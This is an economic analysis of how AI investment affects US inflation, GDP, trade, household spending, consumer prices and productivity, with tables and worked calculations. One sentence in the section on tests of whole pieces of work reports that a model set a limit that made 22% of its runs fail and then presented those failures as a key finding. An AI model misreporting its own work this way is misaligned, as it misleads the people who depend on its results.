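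An import share of 60% is plausible but on the high side. Servers and networking equipment took about 65% of Google's infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald. If all that equipment were imported, the import share would be 65%. Imports make up nearly 70% of US equipment in general, according to the Federal Reserve's *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account, Accessible Data* (2026). At that rate, the import share of a data centre would be about 45%.

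Estimates of how much AI added to US growth in 2025 vary widely. The BIS annual report cites a figure of roughly one percentage point. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put it at "basically zero", according to Gizmodo. The Harvard economist Jason Furman had earlier attributed 92% of growth in the first half of the year to information-processing equipment and software.

Imports account for much of the disagreement. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) subtracted imports and found that tech investment contributed about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points to annualised growth in the first three quarters of 2025, around a fifth of the total. Consumer spending contributed more in every quarter. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives the Fed staff's results for the next two quarters. The table compares contributions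 to growth before and after subtracting imports of computers and parts.

| Estimate | Period | Before imports | After imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First quarter of 2025 | Over 1 point | Almost 0.3 points |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 points | 0.73 points |

By this measure, Goldman's near-zero figure fits late 2025 but not early 2026, when AI accounted for over a third of US growth. *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth*, on the economics blog Econbrowser, takes different figures from the same Fed note (0.63 percentage points of 1.6% growth, rather than 0.73 of 2.1%), but the share is still over a third.

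Timing probably explains some of the movement between quarters. In early 2025 American firms rushed to import goods ahead of the tariffs, and computer imports grew at an annual rate of 236%. Machines that arrived in March may have sat in a warehouse until June. Subtracting them on arrival would make AI's contribution look too small in the first quarter and too large in the second.

The result also depends on what counts as AI. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the bank ING, Knightley tries several definitions for the year to the second quarter of 2026. Information-processing equipment, software and data centres together account for 50% of growth, but that category includes photocopiers and medical instruments. A narrower group of computers and software accounts for 44%, or 36% after subtracting net imports of computers and chips. Since some of the remaining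 spending has nothing to do with AI, Knightley estimates AI's share at about a third.

Official figures may also understate how much AI adds to US GDP. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but relies on factories in Asia to make them. Carpinelli and colleagues note that if statisticians don't record all of Nvidia's profit on those designs as an export of services, part of the value is missing from US GDP. In September 2025 Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had added $160 billion to the US economy since 2022, of which official GDP showed only $45 billion, according to Fortune (2025). The full amount equals 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, compared with 0.1 points in the official figures.

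For US inflation, the figures that subtract imports are the better guide, because a server assembled in Mexico uses no American labour. But a contribution to growth measures only the change in spending. If the company in the example builds another $100 billion data centre the next year, the spending adds nothing to growth, but demand and the pressure on prices stay as high as before. If 40% of the Bulletin's 0.8% goes to American producers, the direct demand on them is about 0.3% of GDP, and Taylor's rule would raise the policy rate by less than 0.2 points in response. This estimate excludes what those producers' workers and owners then spend, and all the spending that comes from higher share prices.

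### Where the money goes abroad

AI goods make up about 15% of world goods trade but accounted for nearly half of its growth in early 2025, according to World Trade Organization figures in de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*. AI goods rose from 15% of US imports in 2023 to 23% in 2025. Asia has kept about 60% of the US market for these goods, and other Asian economies have replaced most of the share that China lost. Mexico and Vietnam are large suppliers of finished servers.

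*Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) gives a reason to expect these imports to continue. Each generation of AI equipment is cheaper and more powerful than the last, but companies benefit only if they keep buying the new machines. Past technology shocks of this kind weakened the US current account (the balance of trade and other income with the rest of the world) for a long time.

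A large part of the rise in AI exports comes from higher prices rather than larger volumes. This has improved the terms of trade of Korea, Chinese Taipei, Malaysia and Singapore. For example, if Korea sells 100 chips at $10 each, it can buy 10 barrels of oil at $100 a barrel. If the chip price rises to $12, it can buy 12 barrels. Korea's real GDP hasn't changed, because it still makes 100 chips, but its people can afford more. A central bank that watched only real GDP would miss this source of demand.

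If oil in this example then rises to $120 a barrel, Korea is back to getting ten barrels. Before the war in Iran, Korea and Malaysia bought between 60% and 70% of their oil from the Gulf, so the energy shock has offset some of their gains from chips.

The effect on consumer spending in Korea depends on who receives the gain. Five firms earned 43% of the country's export income in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27% two years earlier. Bonuses and taxes would spread some of that money through the economy. If the firms keep it, pay down debt or invest it abroad, it adds little to spending at home. Aldasoro and colleagues also warn that large export windfalls could feed bubbles in domestic asset prices, even while consumer price inflation is still low.

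The countries that buy this equipment face higher import prices, and Aldasoro and colleagues find that the terms of trade have worsened in economies with more AI digital infrastructure. Where little of this infrastructure is being built, the central bank has a case for looking through the higher import prices, as it would with a rise in oil prices.

The same boom can therefore justify a higher policy rate in Korea, where it raises incomes, and no change or even a cut in a country that only pays more for its computers. The United States fits both descriptions, since it imports the hardware but also owns many of the companies that profit from it. Exchange rates complicate the comparison, because a stronger won would help restrain inflation and reduce how much Korea's central bank needs to raise rates.

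### Spending out of share gains

AI firms made up 24% of the value of the US stock market in 2022 and 40% in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose by about 80%. If the whole market grew at that rate, AI firms tripled in value, all other firms rose by about 40%, and AI firms accounted for around 60% of the total gain.

People who own shares may spend more when share prices rise, even if they don't sell. They feel richer in the long run, can borrow more easily and see less need to save for emergencies. Economists measure this wealth effect by how much more people spend per year for each extra dollar of wealth. Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025), in *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*, compared US consumption with household wealth and income since 1989. They found that the fifth of households with the highest incomes spent 0.8 cents more for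 each extra dollar, while everyone else spent 7.5 cents more. By type of wealth, the figure was about 1 cent for shares and about 5 cents for housing.

The top fifth of households by income hold about 87% of US stocks and mutual funds, according to Axios' *Stocks make the rich richer. Everyone else, not so much* (2026). Their holdings grew from $45 trillion to $55 trillion in the year to June 2026. If they spent an extra 0.8 cents a year for each dollar gained, the $10 trillion increase would add $80 billion to annual spending, or about 0.25% of GDP.

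Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, estimates that consumers spend 5 cents more for each extra dollar of share wealth, up from less than 2 cents in 2010, according to Fortune (2025). At that rate, the same gain would add $500 billion to spending, or 1.5% of GDP. But the article also gives the estimate as a 0.05% rise in consumer spending for each 1% rise in share wealth, which is only about 2 cents per dollar. The two versions can't both be right, and for this gain they differ by nearly 1% of GDP.

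Estimates for the whole economy vary just as widely. *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?* (Bigot and Espic, 2026), from the Banque de France, attributes about half of the 2.1% rise in US consumption in 2025 to growing household wealth, which would be around 0.7 points of GDP growth. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, estimates that wealth effects added just 0.1 points that year. The Banque de France model uses data from 1990 to 2019, so it assumes that households respond to an AI boom as they did to earlier share and house-price booms. Neither estimate separates AI from other causes of rising wealth.

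Knightley tries to isolate AI's effect on spending. He takes the $33 trillion rise in household financial assets since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, assumes 1.5 cents of spending per dollar and gets about $500 billion. He then spreads this over the whole period to get $144 billion a year, or 0.44% of GDP. But Beach and colleagues measure annual spending for each dollar of wealth that people hold, so by their definition households would now be spending the full $500 billion extra every year. Knightley's method therefore understates the effect on the level of demand, though he also overstates it by crediting AI with the entire rise in assets, some of which comes from new savings and from companies with no link to AI.

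Despite these problems, the wealth effect could well be larger than data-centre construction's direct effect on American producers, which is about 0.3% of GDP. It's also harder to see, because it appears in spending on things such as restaurants and holidays rather than in tech investment.

The effect of share prices on consumption probably matters less in Europe. Shares made up nearly 40% of gross household wealth in the United States in 2025, compared with 15% in France, where many of them are stakes in unlisted businesses. Bigot and Espic add that US interest rates affect consumption quickly through share prices, whereas euro area rates work mainly through credit and incomes. A central bank in Europe would therefore have less AI-driven consumption to restrain, but its interest rates would take longer to have an effect.

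### Borrowed money and the risk of a sudden stop

Until recently, the four big tech companies could pay for data centres out of their own profits. Their combined free cash flow, the money left over after running costs and investment, fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

Companies have turned to debt to fill the gap. AI firms sold $243 billion of bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023, raising their share of all non-financial corporate bonds from about 4% to 8%. They also borrow from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. These outstanding loans grew from almost nothing in 2016 to $200 billion in 2025.

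Borrowing makes the demand from AI investment less secure. A higher policy rate may barely affect a company that builds with its own cash, but one that borrows has to pay more interest, and lenders can stop lending altogether if they lose confidence. Central banks therefore have more influence over the boom than they did in 2023, and are more likely to end it by accident. The BIS points to further risks in contracts that outsiders can't easily examine. Third parties increasingly build data centres and lease them to tech companies on long contracts with exit clauses, and chip makers invest in AI firms that then promise to buy their chips.

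Other evidence suggests the spending won't stop suddenly. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that a rack of 72 advanced Nvidia chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. Running it costs about $0.2 million, so a fully used rack pays for itself within about a year. But rents are that high because computing power is scarce. If demand for AI services disappoints, rents and usage will both fall as the racks now on order arrive.

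By a rough calculation, if US spending on data centres and IT factories fell by half, from 0.8% to 0.4% of GDP, and imports made up 60% of the lost purchases, American production would fall by about 0.16% of GDP. The chip exporters would lose more in dollars, and their economies are much smaller. Falling share prices could hurt the United States more than the lost construction. The Econbrowser post *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) considers a case in which real household wealth merely stops growing in 2026, which would take a fall of about 7% in the S&P 500 between June and December. Consumption growth would then be about one percentage point lower and GDP growth about two thirds of a point lower. These figures rely on the Banque de France estimate, and the loss would be far smaller if INSEE's is more accurate.

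Lower demand would push inflation down, though perhaps slowly, as in the St. Louis Fed's simulation of a productivity gain that never arrives. Chip prices could fall faster, lowering incomes in Korea and Chinese Taipei but helping countries that import equipment. The finished data centres would remain, so computing power would become cheap even if their builders had lost money. The BIS expects tighter credit to spread to smaller firms with no connection to AI, which would weaken demand further.

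### Whether the spending exceeds what the economy can supply

Aldasoro and colleagues also compare countries by the AI preparedness index (AIPI), an IMF score of how ready each was to adopt AI in 2023. Among 14 rich countries, they find that business investment has grown faster since the end of 2023 in the high-scoring group than in the low-scoring group. Across 32 economies, those with high scores also have higher total investment relative to GDP. The economists infer that the extra business investment hasn't displaced investment in housing or public projects.

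This is weak evidence that AI caused the difference. A country scores well if it has good digital networks and skilled workers, and both attract investment with or without AI. In a group of 14, the United States alone can shift the average, and countries also differed in their exposure to tariffs. The comparison of total investment uses its level, so it can't distinguish a country that had invested heavily for decades from one where AI had just started a boom. The evidence would be more convincing if the gap had opened only after ChatGPT came out and were much wider for servers than for trucks.

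Knightley finds that US business investment outside tech was lower than a year earlier in every quarter from the end of 2024 to the start of 2026, and thinks AI spending took its place. If data centres outbid other projects for electricians, transformers and loans, demand was pushing against the limits of supply. But if high interest rates and tariffs had already put those projects on hold, AI companies may have hired people who would otherwise have been short of work. The investment figures would be the same in both cases, but the first calls for a higher policy rate.

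There are some signs of physical limits. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 investment by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and the BIS reports shortages of electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment. These delays and shortages show that particular inputs are scarce, which can happen even when the wider economy has workers to spare. Spending totals also don't show whether companies are buying more or paying higher prices, because a company's bill for transformers rises by the same amount whether it buys 10% more of them or pays 10% more for each.

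## What prices show so far

Price indices can separate those two cases because they track the price of the same item from month to month. An index for AI equipment as a whole first requires deciding which goods count. Waugh (2026), an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, did this in *Trade in AI-Related Products* by having a large language model rate each of the 18,364 ten-digit product codes that US customs uses as having high, medium or low relevance to AI infrastructure. According to Horwich (2026), in *Much more than microchips*, 645 codes got the top rating. Computer hardware makes up about half of the trade in these goods. The other half includes power equipment, cooling systems, networking gear and refined copper.

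A language model might label a product as AI-related because its training data included news of booming sales, and the AI-related group would then show a boom because of how it was selected. Waugh got similar results with differently worded instructions and with a cruder matching method that used no language model. US imports of the high and low groups also moved together until 2024, then diverged. By January 2026, imports of the high group were 111% above their 2023 average and those of the low group were 14% below it.

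Those figures are dollar values, and Axios points out in *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026) that Waugh doesn't separate prices from volumes. Aldasoro and colleagues use his classification to separate the two for US exports. They find that export prices for goods with high AI content have risen markedly over two years, while prices for other goods have fallen or stayed roughly flat.

Tariffs probably don't explain this gap. US tariffs apply to imports, so they can raise export prices only by making foreign parts more expensive. AI goods also faced a lower effective tariff than other goods at the end of 2025 (4.5% compared with 12.1%), so if tariffs were behind the rise in export prices, the other goods should have gone up more. The evidence that AI demand raised prices is weaker for goods like copper, which builders and carmakers also buy.

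Export prices affect what households pay only indirectly, since few households buy servers. AI demand affects consumer prices mostly through things that data centres and households both need, such as memory chips and electricity, and through the software companies that sell AI features.

### How much one price can add to inflation

An item's contribution to inflation is simple to calculate:

contribution = share of the basket × price change

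If an item makes up 1% of household spending and its price rises by 10%, it adds 0.1 percentage points to inflation. An item that makes up 0.1% would have to double in price to add the same amount.

The United States has two main baskets. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles the consumer price index (CPI), which covers what urban households pay themselves. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the PCE index, which also includes spending on their behalf, such as health care that an employer's insurance pays for. The BEA takes many of its prices from the CPI but gives them different weights.

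Software and accessories make up only 0.03% of the CPI basket, according to BLS's *Table 6. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026), but about 1% of the PCE basket, according to Star-Telegram's *Goldman Sachs sees new inflation pressure from AI* (2026). A 20% rise in software prices would therefore add about 0.2 percentage points to PCE inflation but less than 0.01 points to CPI inflation.

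Core indices leave out food and energy, so every remaining item has a larger share. Computers make up 0.32% of the CPI but 0.41% of the core CPI. Because electricity is excluded, core indices reflect higher electricity prices, the most familiar complaint about data centres, only where firms pass on their own power bills.

### Memory chips in computers and phones

AI servers need a lot of memory, and makers of laptops and phones compete for the same chips. Bank of America analysts estimate that memory makes up 35% to 40% of what cloud companies invest in AI, two to three times the historical level. A 32-gigabyte memory kit that cost about $110 on Amazon in mid-2025 cost $415 a year later. Wholesale prices of electronics and accessories rose 27.6% in the year to June 2026, according to RSM's *Market minute PPI capturing AI supply shock*.

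Shoppers have so far paid for only part of this increase. Goldman's equity analysts expected average selling prices of computers and non-Apple smartphones to rise by about 10% in 2026, according to *Goldman*, an article for Fortune (Lichtenberg, 2026). Suppose a $1,000 laptop contains that $110 memory kit. At the new memory price, the laptop would cost $305 more to make, and passing on the whole amount would raise its price by about 30%. A 10% rise would pass on about a third of the added cost. The real proportion may well be higher, since large manufacturers buy on contract and probably haven't faced the full increase that Amazon's customers saw.

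Incomplete pass-through can mean that makers are accepting lower profits or that more price rises are coming. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said in June that increases were unavoidable. Prices of computers and related equipment then rose at an annual rate of 25% in the three months to October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026). That is about 5.7% over the three months. Nearly all of the increase came in August and September, and prices rose only 0.5% in October.

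Smartphone prices rose by 1.4% in October, the month Apple launched its iPhone Duo. This was the largest monthly rise on record. The record is so low because BLS deducts the value of improvements such as better cameras, so phones usually get cheaper in the index even if the shop price stays the same. Thomas Carroll of the investment bank Stifel says 2026 is the first year in 65 in which technology goods prices have risen faster than wages.

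However, a single month is weak evidence. The standard error for smartphones is about 0.8 points, so even a record rise of 1.4% is within the usual margin of error. Prices of furniture and bedding, which contain few memory chips, rose by 1.2% in October, more than twice as much as computer prices. So part of the rise in electronics prices could come from tariffs or shipping costs, though as of May a tariff exemption still covered much of consumer electronics.

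The effect on overall inflation is also small. Computers and telephone equipment together make up 0.72% of the CPI basket. If the prices of both rose by 10% in a year, that would add 0.07 percentage points to CPI inflation and 0.09 percentage points to core CPI inflation.

### AI features in software subscriptions

Microsoft raised the price of its personal Microsoft 365 subscription by 30% in January 2025, its first increase ever. Adobe soon raised the price of a photography plan by 50%, and Intuit raised the price of QuickBooks, its accounting software, by 45% in August 2025. All three companies had added AI features. In July 2026 Microsoft raised the prices of two business plans, one by 13%, from $23 to $26 a month, and the other by 8%, from $36 to $39.

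It's hard to tell how much of these price increases covers the cost of AI, because outsiders don't know what the companies spend to run the AI features for each subscriber. Lichtenberg describes the new features as cover for raising prices. If that's right, the companies are widening their profit margins, and prices might not fall even if computing gets cheaper. The price of business subscriptions affects households only indirectly, when the firms that buy them raise their own prices.

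A one-off price increase raises the 12-month inflation rate for a year and then drops out of the comparison, so software can keep adding to inflation only if companies keep raising prices. Microsoft's 2025 increase had dropped out by early 2026 and Intuit's by that autumn, although customers on annual plans may have started paying the new price later.

Goldman notes that these increases enter the inflation figures without any adjustment for quality, as if the AI features were worth nothing. If a $100 subscription goes up to $130 and the new features are worth $20 to the average customer, the price of the old service has risen by 10%, but the index records 30%. If the subscription makes up 1% of the basket, it adds 0.3 percentage points to measured inflation instead of 0.1.

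A central bank that followed Taylor's rule and responded to the extra 0.2 points would set its policy rate 0.3 points too high. The same mistake makes real output look smaller than it is, because statisticians divide spending by an overstated price.

The right adjustment isn't obvious, though. A customer who never uses the AI features and can't buy the old version is paying 30% more for the same thing. Statisticians often value an improvement by what people pay for it separately, but they can't do that if the company sells it only in a bundle.

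After earlier increases, CPI prices for software and accessories recently fell, by 2.2% in August and 1.5% in October. The October fall is within the margin of error, but together the two falls suggest that the steepest increases may be over, at least for now.

### Data centres and electricity bills

US electricity prices rose by 6.3% in the year to January 2026, according to BLS figures in climateerinvest's *BLS* (2026), a blog post. Monthly changes in BLS's *Consumer Price Index* (2026) add up to a 2.7% rise in the seven months from April to October, an annual rate of about 4.7%. So electricity inflation has slowed a little while data centres have kept expanding.

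Goldman estimates that data centres use about 6% of US electricity now and will use about 11% by the end of the decade. If total consumption grows by 2.5% a year until 2030, data centres would account for nearly 60% of the growth. They wouldn't necessarily account for the same share of the rise in bills, because utilities also pay for fuel, repairs and replacing old equipment. The price of a kilowatt-hour rose 27% between May 2022 and May 2026, a period that began six months before ChatGPT's release.

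Higher electricity costs usually reach household bills slowly, because regulators set or approve the rates that many households pay and utilities recover the cost of new power lines and plants over many years. Bills may therefore keep rising after a data-centre boom has ended. Goldman expects electricity costs to add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to overall PCE inflation over the next couple of years. By comparison, a 4.7% rise in electricity prices, from all causes, adds about 0.12 points to CPI inflation.

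Philip Lane, the chief economist of the European Central Bank, argues that AI's effect on inflation depends on whether energy supply keeps up with the demand for computing. Suppose, for example, that data centres need an extra 1% of the electricity supply and nobody builds new plants. The price has to rise until other customers use 1% less. Most people don't cut back much when power gets more expensive, so assume that a 10% price rise reduces their use by 2%. The price then has to rise by 5%, which raises the CPI by about 0.13%. If power companies can supply the extra 1% at the old cost, the price doesn't have to rise.

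American electricity supply has responded to higher demand. Output was flat for more than a decade but rose by 2.5% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025, and in March 2026 it was 3% higher than a year before, according to David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management. Prices have still kept rising, perhaps because new supply costs more than existing supply. The war in Iran makes Lane's condition harder to meet wherever power stations depend on imported gas, because the same growth in computing then has to be powered with scarcer fuel.

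### Goldman's estimates for all three routes

In an estimate published in May 2026, Abecasis found that AI-related price pressures from these routes combined had added about 0.3 percentage points to core PCE inflation and 0.1 points to core CPI inflation over the previous year. He expected them to add the same amount over the next 12 months.

The basket shares make both of Abecasis's figures plausible. A 10% rise in computer and phone prices would have added 0.09 percentage points to core CPI inflation, close to his figure of 0.1. A 20% rise in software prices would add almost nothing to that index but about 0.2 points to the PCE index, which would account for the difference between his two figures. This is a rough reconstruction, not his own calculation. If it's about right, most of the effect on the Fed's preferred measure comes from software, where the missing quality adjustment matters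 most. The title of his note, "AI and (measured) inflation", suggests that he had this problem in mind.

In July another Goldman economist, Megan Peters, estimated that AI was adding about 0.2 percentage points a year to core PCE inflation, and she expected the effect to reach 0.5 points by the end of 2026. Her estimate for Canada, Australia, Europe, the United Kingdom and Japan averaged 0.1 points. She concluded that AI is raising inflation mostly in the United States.

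But part of that difference arises because software and accessories have less than half the weight in other rich countries' price indices that they have in the US PCE index. If the price of a Microsoft subscription rose equally in Germany and the US, the German inflation rate would move less.

Goldman is an investment bank whose clients have a lot of money in the AI boom, so official figures are a useful check on its estimates. The BLS data support the rough size of those estimates but can't confirm that AI is the cause, because BLS records the prices of goods such as laptops without trying to explain them.

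These estimates also leave out part of the demand channel, because they cover goods and services that AI makes scarcer or more elaborate but not the restaurant meals and holidays that shareholders buy with their gains. Restaurant and takeaway prices rose by 0.5% in October, the largest rise since December 2025. Some of that could be due to the stock market, and some to wages or the cost of beef. But families that pay more for phones and electricity have less to spend on everything else, which restrains other prices.

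### The October 2026 figures

CPI inflation was 2.4% in January 2026, before the war in Iran, and 4.2% in May. BLS couldn't publish a 12-month rate for October 2026 because a government shutdown had stopped it from collecting prices in October 2025. According to *Inflation runs hotter than expected* (Rugaber, 2026), former Fed economist Riccardo Trezzi roughly estimated the October rate at 4.0%, up from 3.7% in September, and core CPI inflation at 2.8%, up from 2.6%.

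Oil has added much more to overall inflation than AI has. Gasoline cost 37.4% more in October than a year earlier. It made up roughly 3% of the basket at the start of those 12 months, so it accounts for about 1.1 of the 4 percentage points of overall inflation. The effect of tariffs is closer in size to that of AI and harder to date, because firms may still be passing on costs from 2025.

The monthly figures show even more clearly how little of the total comes from the items that AI affects most directly.

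| Item | Share of CPI basket | Price change in October | Points added to CPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2.51% | +0.9% | 0.023 |
| Computers and related equipment | 0.32% | +0.5% | 0.002 |
| Telephone equipment | 0.40% | +0.5% | 0.002 |
| Software and accessories | 0.03% | −1.5% | 0.000 |
| Gasoline | 4.08% | +1.0% | 0.042 |
| Food | 13.45% | +0.5% | 0.064 |
| Housing | 35.24% | +0.3% | 0.108 |
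| Whole basket | 100% | +0.4% | 0.35 |

Electricity, computers, phones and software together added less than 0.03 points, about a thirteenth of the month's rise. AI accounts for all of that only if it caused the whole increase in their prices. Electricity prices fell by 0.7% before seasonal adjustment, so the adjusted 0.9% rise means they fell less than they usually do in October.

The PCE index gives these items more weight, and core PCE inflation looks more worrying, having risen from 3.1% to 3.3%. But core prices rose by 0.3% in both September and October, according to BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026). The annual rate went up because the smaller increase of October 2025, around 0.1%, dropped out of the comparison. BLS had collected no survey prices for that month, so BEA must have had less data than usual. Some of the acceleration may therefore come from the gap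 in the 2025 data.

Core inflation of 3.3% is 1.3 points above the Fed's target. By Goldman's figures, AI accounts for 0.2 to 0.5 points of that excess, or between 15% and 40% of it. Some of the rest comes from oil rather than domestic demand, because oil costs affect core prices too. Airline fares, which depend on the cost of jet fuel, rose by more than 4% between July and October.

### When dearer chips become general inflation

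Inflation is a continuing rise in prices in general, which is different from a rise in the price of memory relative to everything else. If the price of memory quadruples and then stays there, it raises the overall price level only once, as a tariff does. An item that makes up 1% of the basket would have to rise in price by 30% every year to add 0.3 points to inflation each year, and its price would more than double in three years.

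A central bank can therefore treat a jump in chip prices much like one in oil prices, as long as it doesn't spread to other prices. It has spread if prices also speed up in parts of the economy that hardly use chips or data centres, and if they keep rising quickly after the original jump has dropped out of the annual comparison. This can happen if workers win higher pay to cover their bills and firms then raise prices to cover the pay. It can also happen without such a spiral if total spending grows fast enough for people to pay more for electronics without cutting back elsewhere.

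By late 2026 US inflation met at least the first part of the test. Core CPI rose by 0.3% in each of the three months to October, an annual rate of about 3.7%. Non-energy services make up 60% of the CPI basket and contain few chips, and their prices also rose by 0.3% in October. Trezzi described inflation as "broad, persistent, a little bit everywhere". Xinhua quoted Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, as saying that America's problem was bigger than an energy shock.

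The breadth of these increases is a reason to worry about inflation, but it doesn't show that AI is the cause. Tariffs, higher fuel costs and strong spending of any kind also raise prices across the economy. In October, consumer spending rose by 0.3% in dollars but fell slightly after inflation, which could mean that higher prices had begun to hold back demand.

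## What experiments and productivity statistics show

The October price figures can't show whether AI has begun to lower firms' costs, because other price pressures could hide the savings. Productivity is a more direct test of the supply channel. Researchers have found large gains from AI on particular tasks, but productivity figures for the whole US economy are much harder to interpret.

### Experiments on single tasks

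Many forecasts of AI's economic effect still rest on two studies of tools that are long out of date. *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) gave 453 professionals short writing assignments and let a random half use ChatGPT. That half took 40% less time, and graders rated their work higher. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed about 5,000 customer-service agents while their company introduced an AI assistant to one group after another. Agents with the assistant solved 14% more problems an hour, with a gain of 34% for beginners and almost none for the most experienced agents.

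Aldasoro and colleagues find that less experienced workers often benefit more in the wider evidence too. This reduces the economy-wide effect because beginners produce less to start with, so the same percentage gain adds less output.

A later experiment found that AI slowed experts down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study by the non-profit METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to work on 246 problems in software projects they knew well. Each problem was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

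METR began a second round with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Programmers who returned from the first study now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Both estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. They probably understate the gain, though, because many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Experiments like this need people willing to work without AI, who are getting harder to find.

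The programmers misjudged their time savings in the first round, and surveys could contain the same error because they depend on what workers believe. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, asked American workers how much time AI saved them. Users reported saving an average of 5.4% of their working hours, from which the economists calculated a productivity gain of about 1.1% across the whole workforce. If users overestimate their savings as badly as METR's programmers did, the real gain could be zero. Musalem cites further St. Louis Fed research in which productivity rose in occupations where AI use became more common. That is better evidence than workers' own estimates, but people in those occupations may also have benefited from other kinds of automation.

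### Tests on whole pieces of work

AI would save far more labour if it could do a job without a person. The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests AI on real freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

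The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set the record, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Both companies have since released stronger models.

In its October round of tests, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

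*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that newer models did better in November, but none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

A score of 82% doesn't mean that AI saves 82% of the labour, because someone has to check its work. Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to write a report and two hours to check one that AI has written. The analyst saves eight hours if the AI's report is good enough and loses two if it's useless, so AI saves time on average only if more than one report in five is good enough. At a success rate of 16%, the average report takes 10.4 hours, slightly longer than without AI, while at 80% it takes four.

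A failed draft can still save time if the analyst can repair it instead of starting again. If the repair takes five hours, the average falls to 6.2 hours even at a success rate of 16%. Whether today's models save labour may therefore depend on how long repairs take, which neither test measures.

The example also suggests that savings could come suddenly. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The researchers expect a much larger economic effect as models reach this level on more tasks. Past productivity figures could then be a poor guide to the next few years.

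### From tasks to the whole economy

A simple formula connects savings on tasks to total factor productivity (TFP):

economy-wide gain ≈ share of tasks affected × cost saving on those tasks

The share weights each task by its cost. If customer service accounts for 2% of all costs and AI makes it 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.2% fewer resources. The saving has to be calculated after subtracting what firms pay for the AI.

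Daron Acemoglu used this approach in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He averaged the 40% and 14% from the two 2023 studies to get a 27% saving in labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade.

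Larger inputs produce very different results. In the table, only the first row comes from Acemoglu.

| Case | Share of tasks affected | Total cost saving | TFP gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 0.07 points |
| Wider use | 20% | 25% | 5% | 0.5 points |
| Very wide use | 50% | 30% | 15% | 1.4 points |

The second row matches the median forecast in the Bulletin by Aldasoro and colleagues, a gain of around 0.5 percentage points in annual TFP growth. Assuming Acemoglu's labour share, AI would have to nearly halve labour costs on a fifth of all work in the economy to produce that gain.

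Published forecasts vary by a factor of nearly twenty. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put other researchers' estimates into Acemoglu's formula and got gains of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a median of 0.68. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI could add about 1.5 points a year to US labour productivity growth, which is a broader measure because it includes the effect of giving workers more equipment.

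Acemoglu's inputs now look too low. His 23% figure comes from a study of software that interprets images, which had little to do with the chatbots of 2024 and has even less to do with the AI agents of 2026. But the tests at Epoch and on freelance projects don't yet support the figures in the third row. The formula also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which could matter more than cheaper office work in the long run. It is accurate only for fairly small changes.

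If TFP grows by an extra 0.5 points a year and nothing else changes, firms' costs grow by about half a point less. That would more than offset the 0.3 points of inflation that Abecasis attributes to AI-related price pressures. With Acemoglu's figure, the reduction in cost growth would be too small to notice. Even the larger effect might not lower inflation by half a point, because wages would probably rise with productivity and the gain may come mostly towards the end of the decade.

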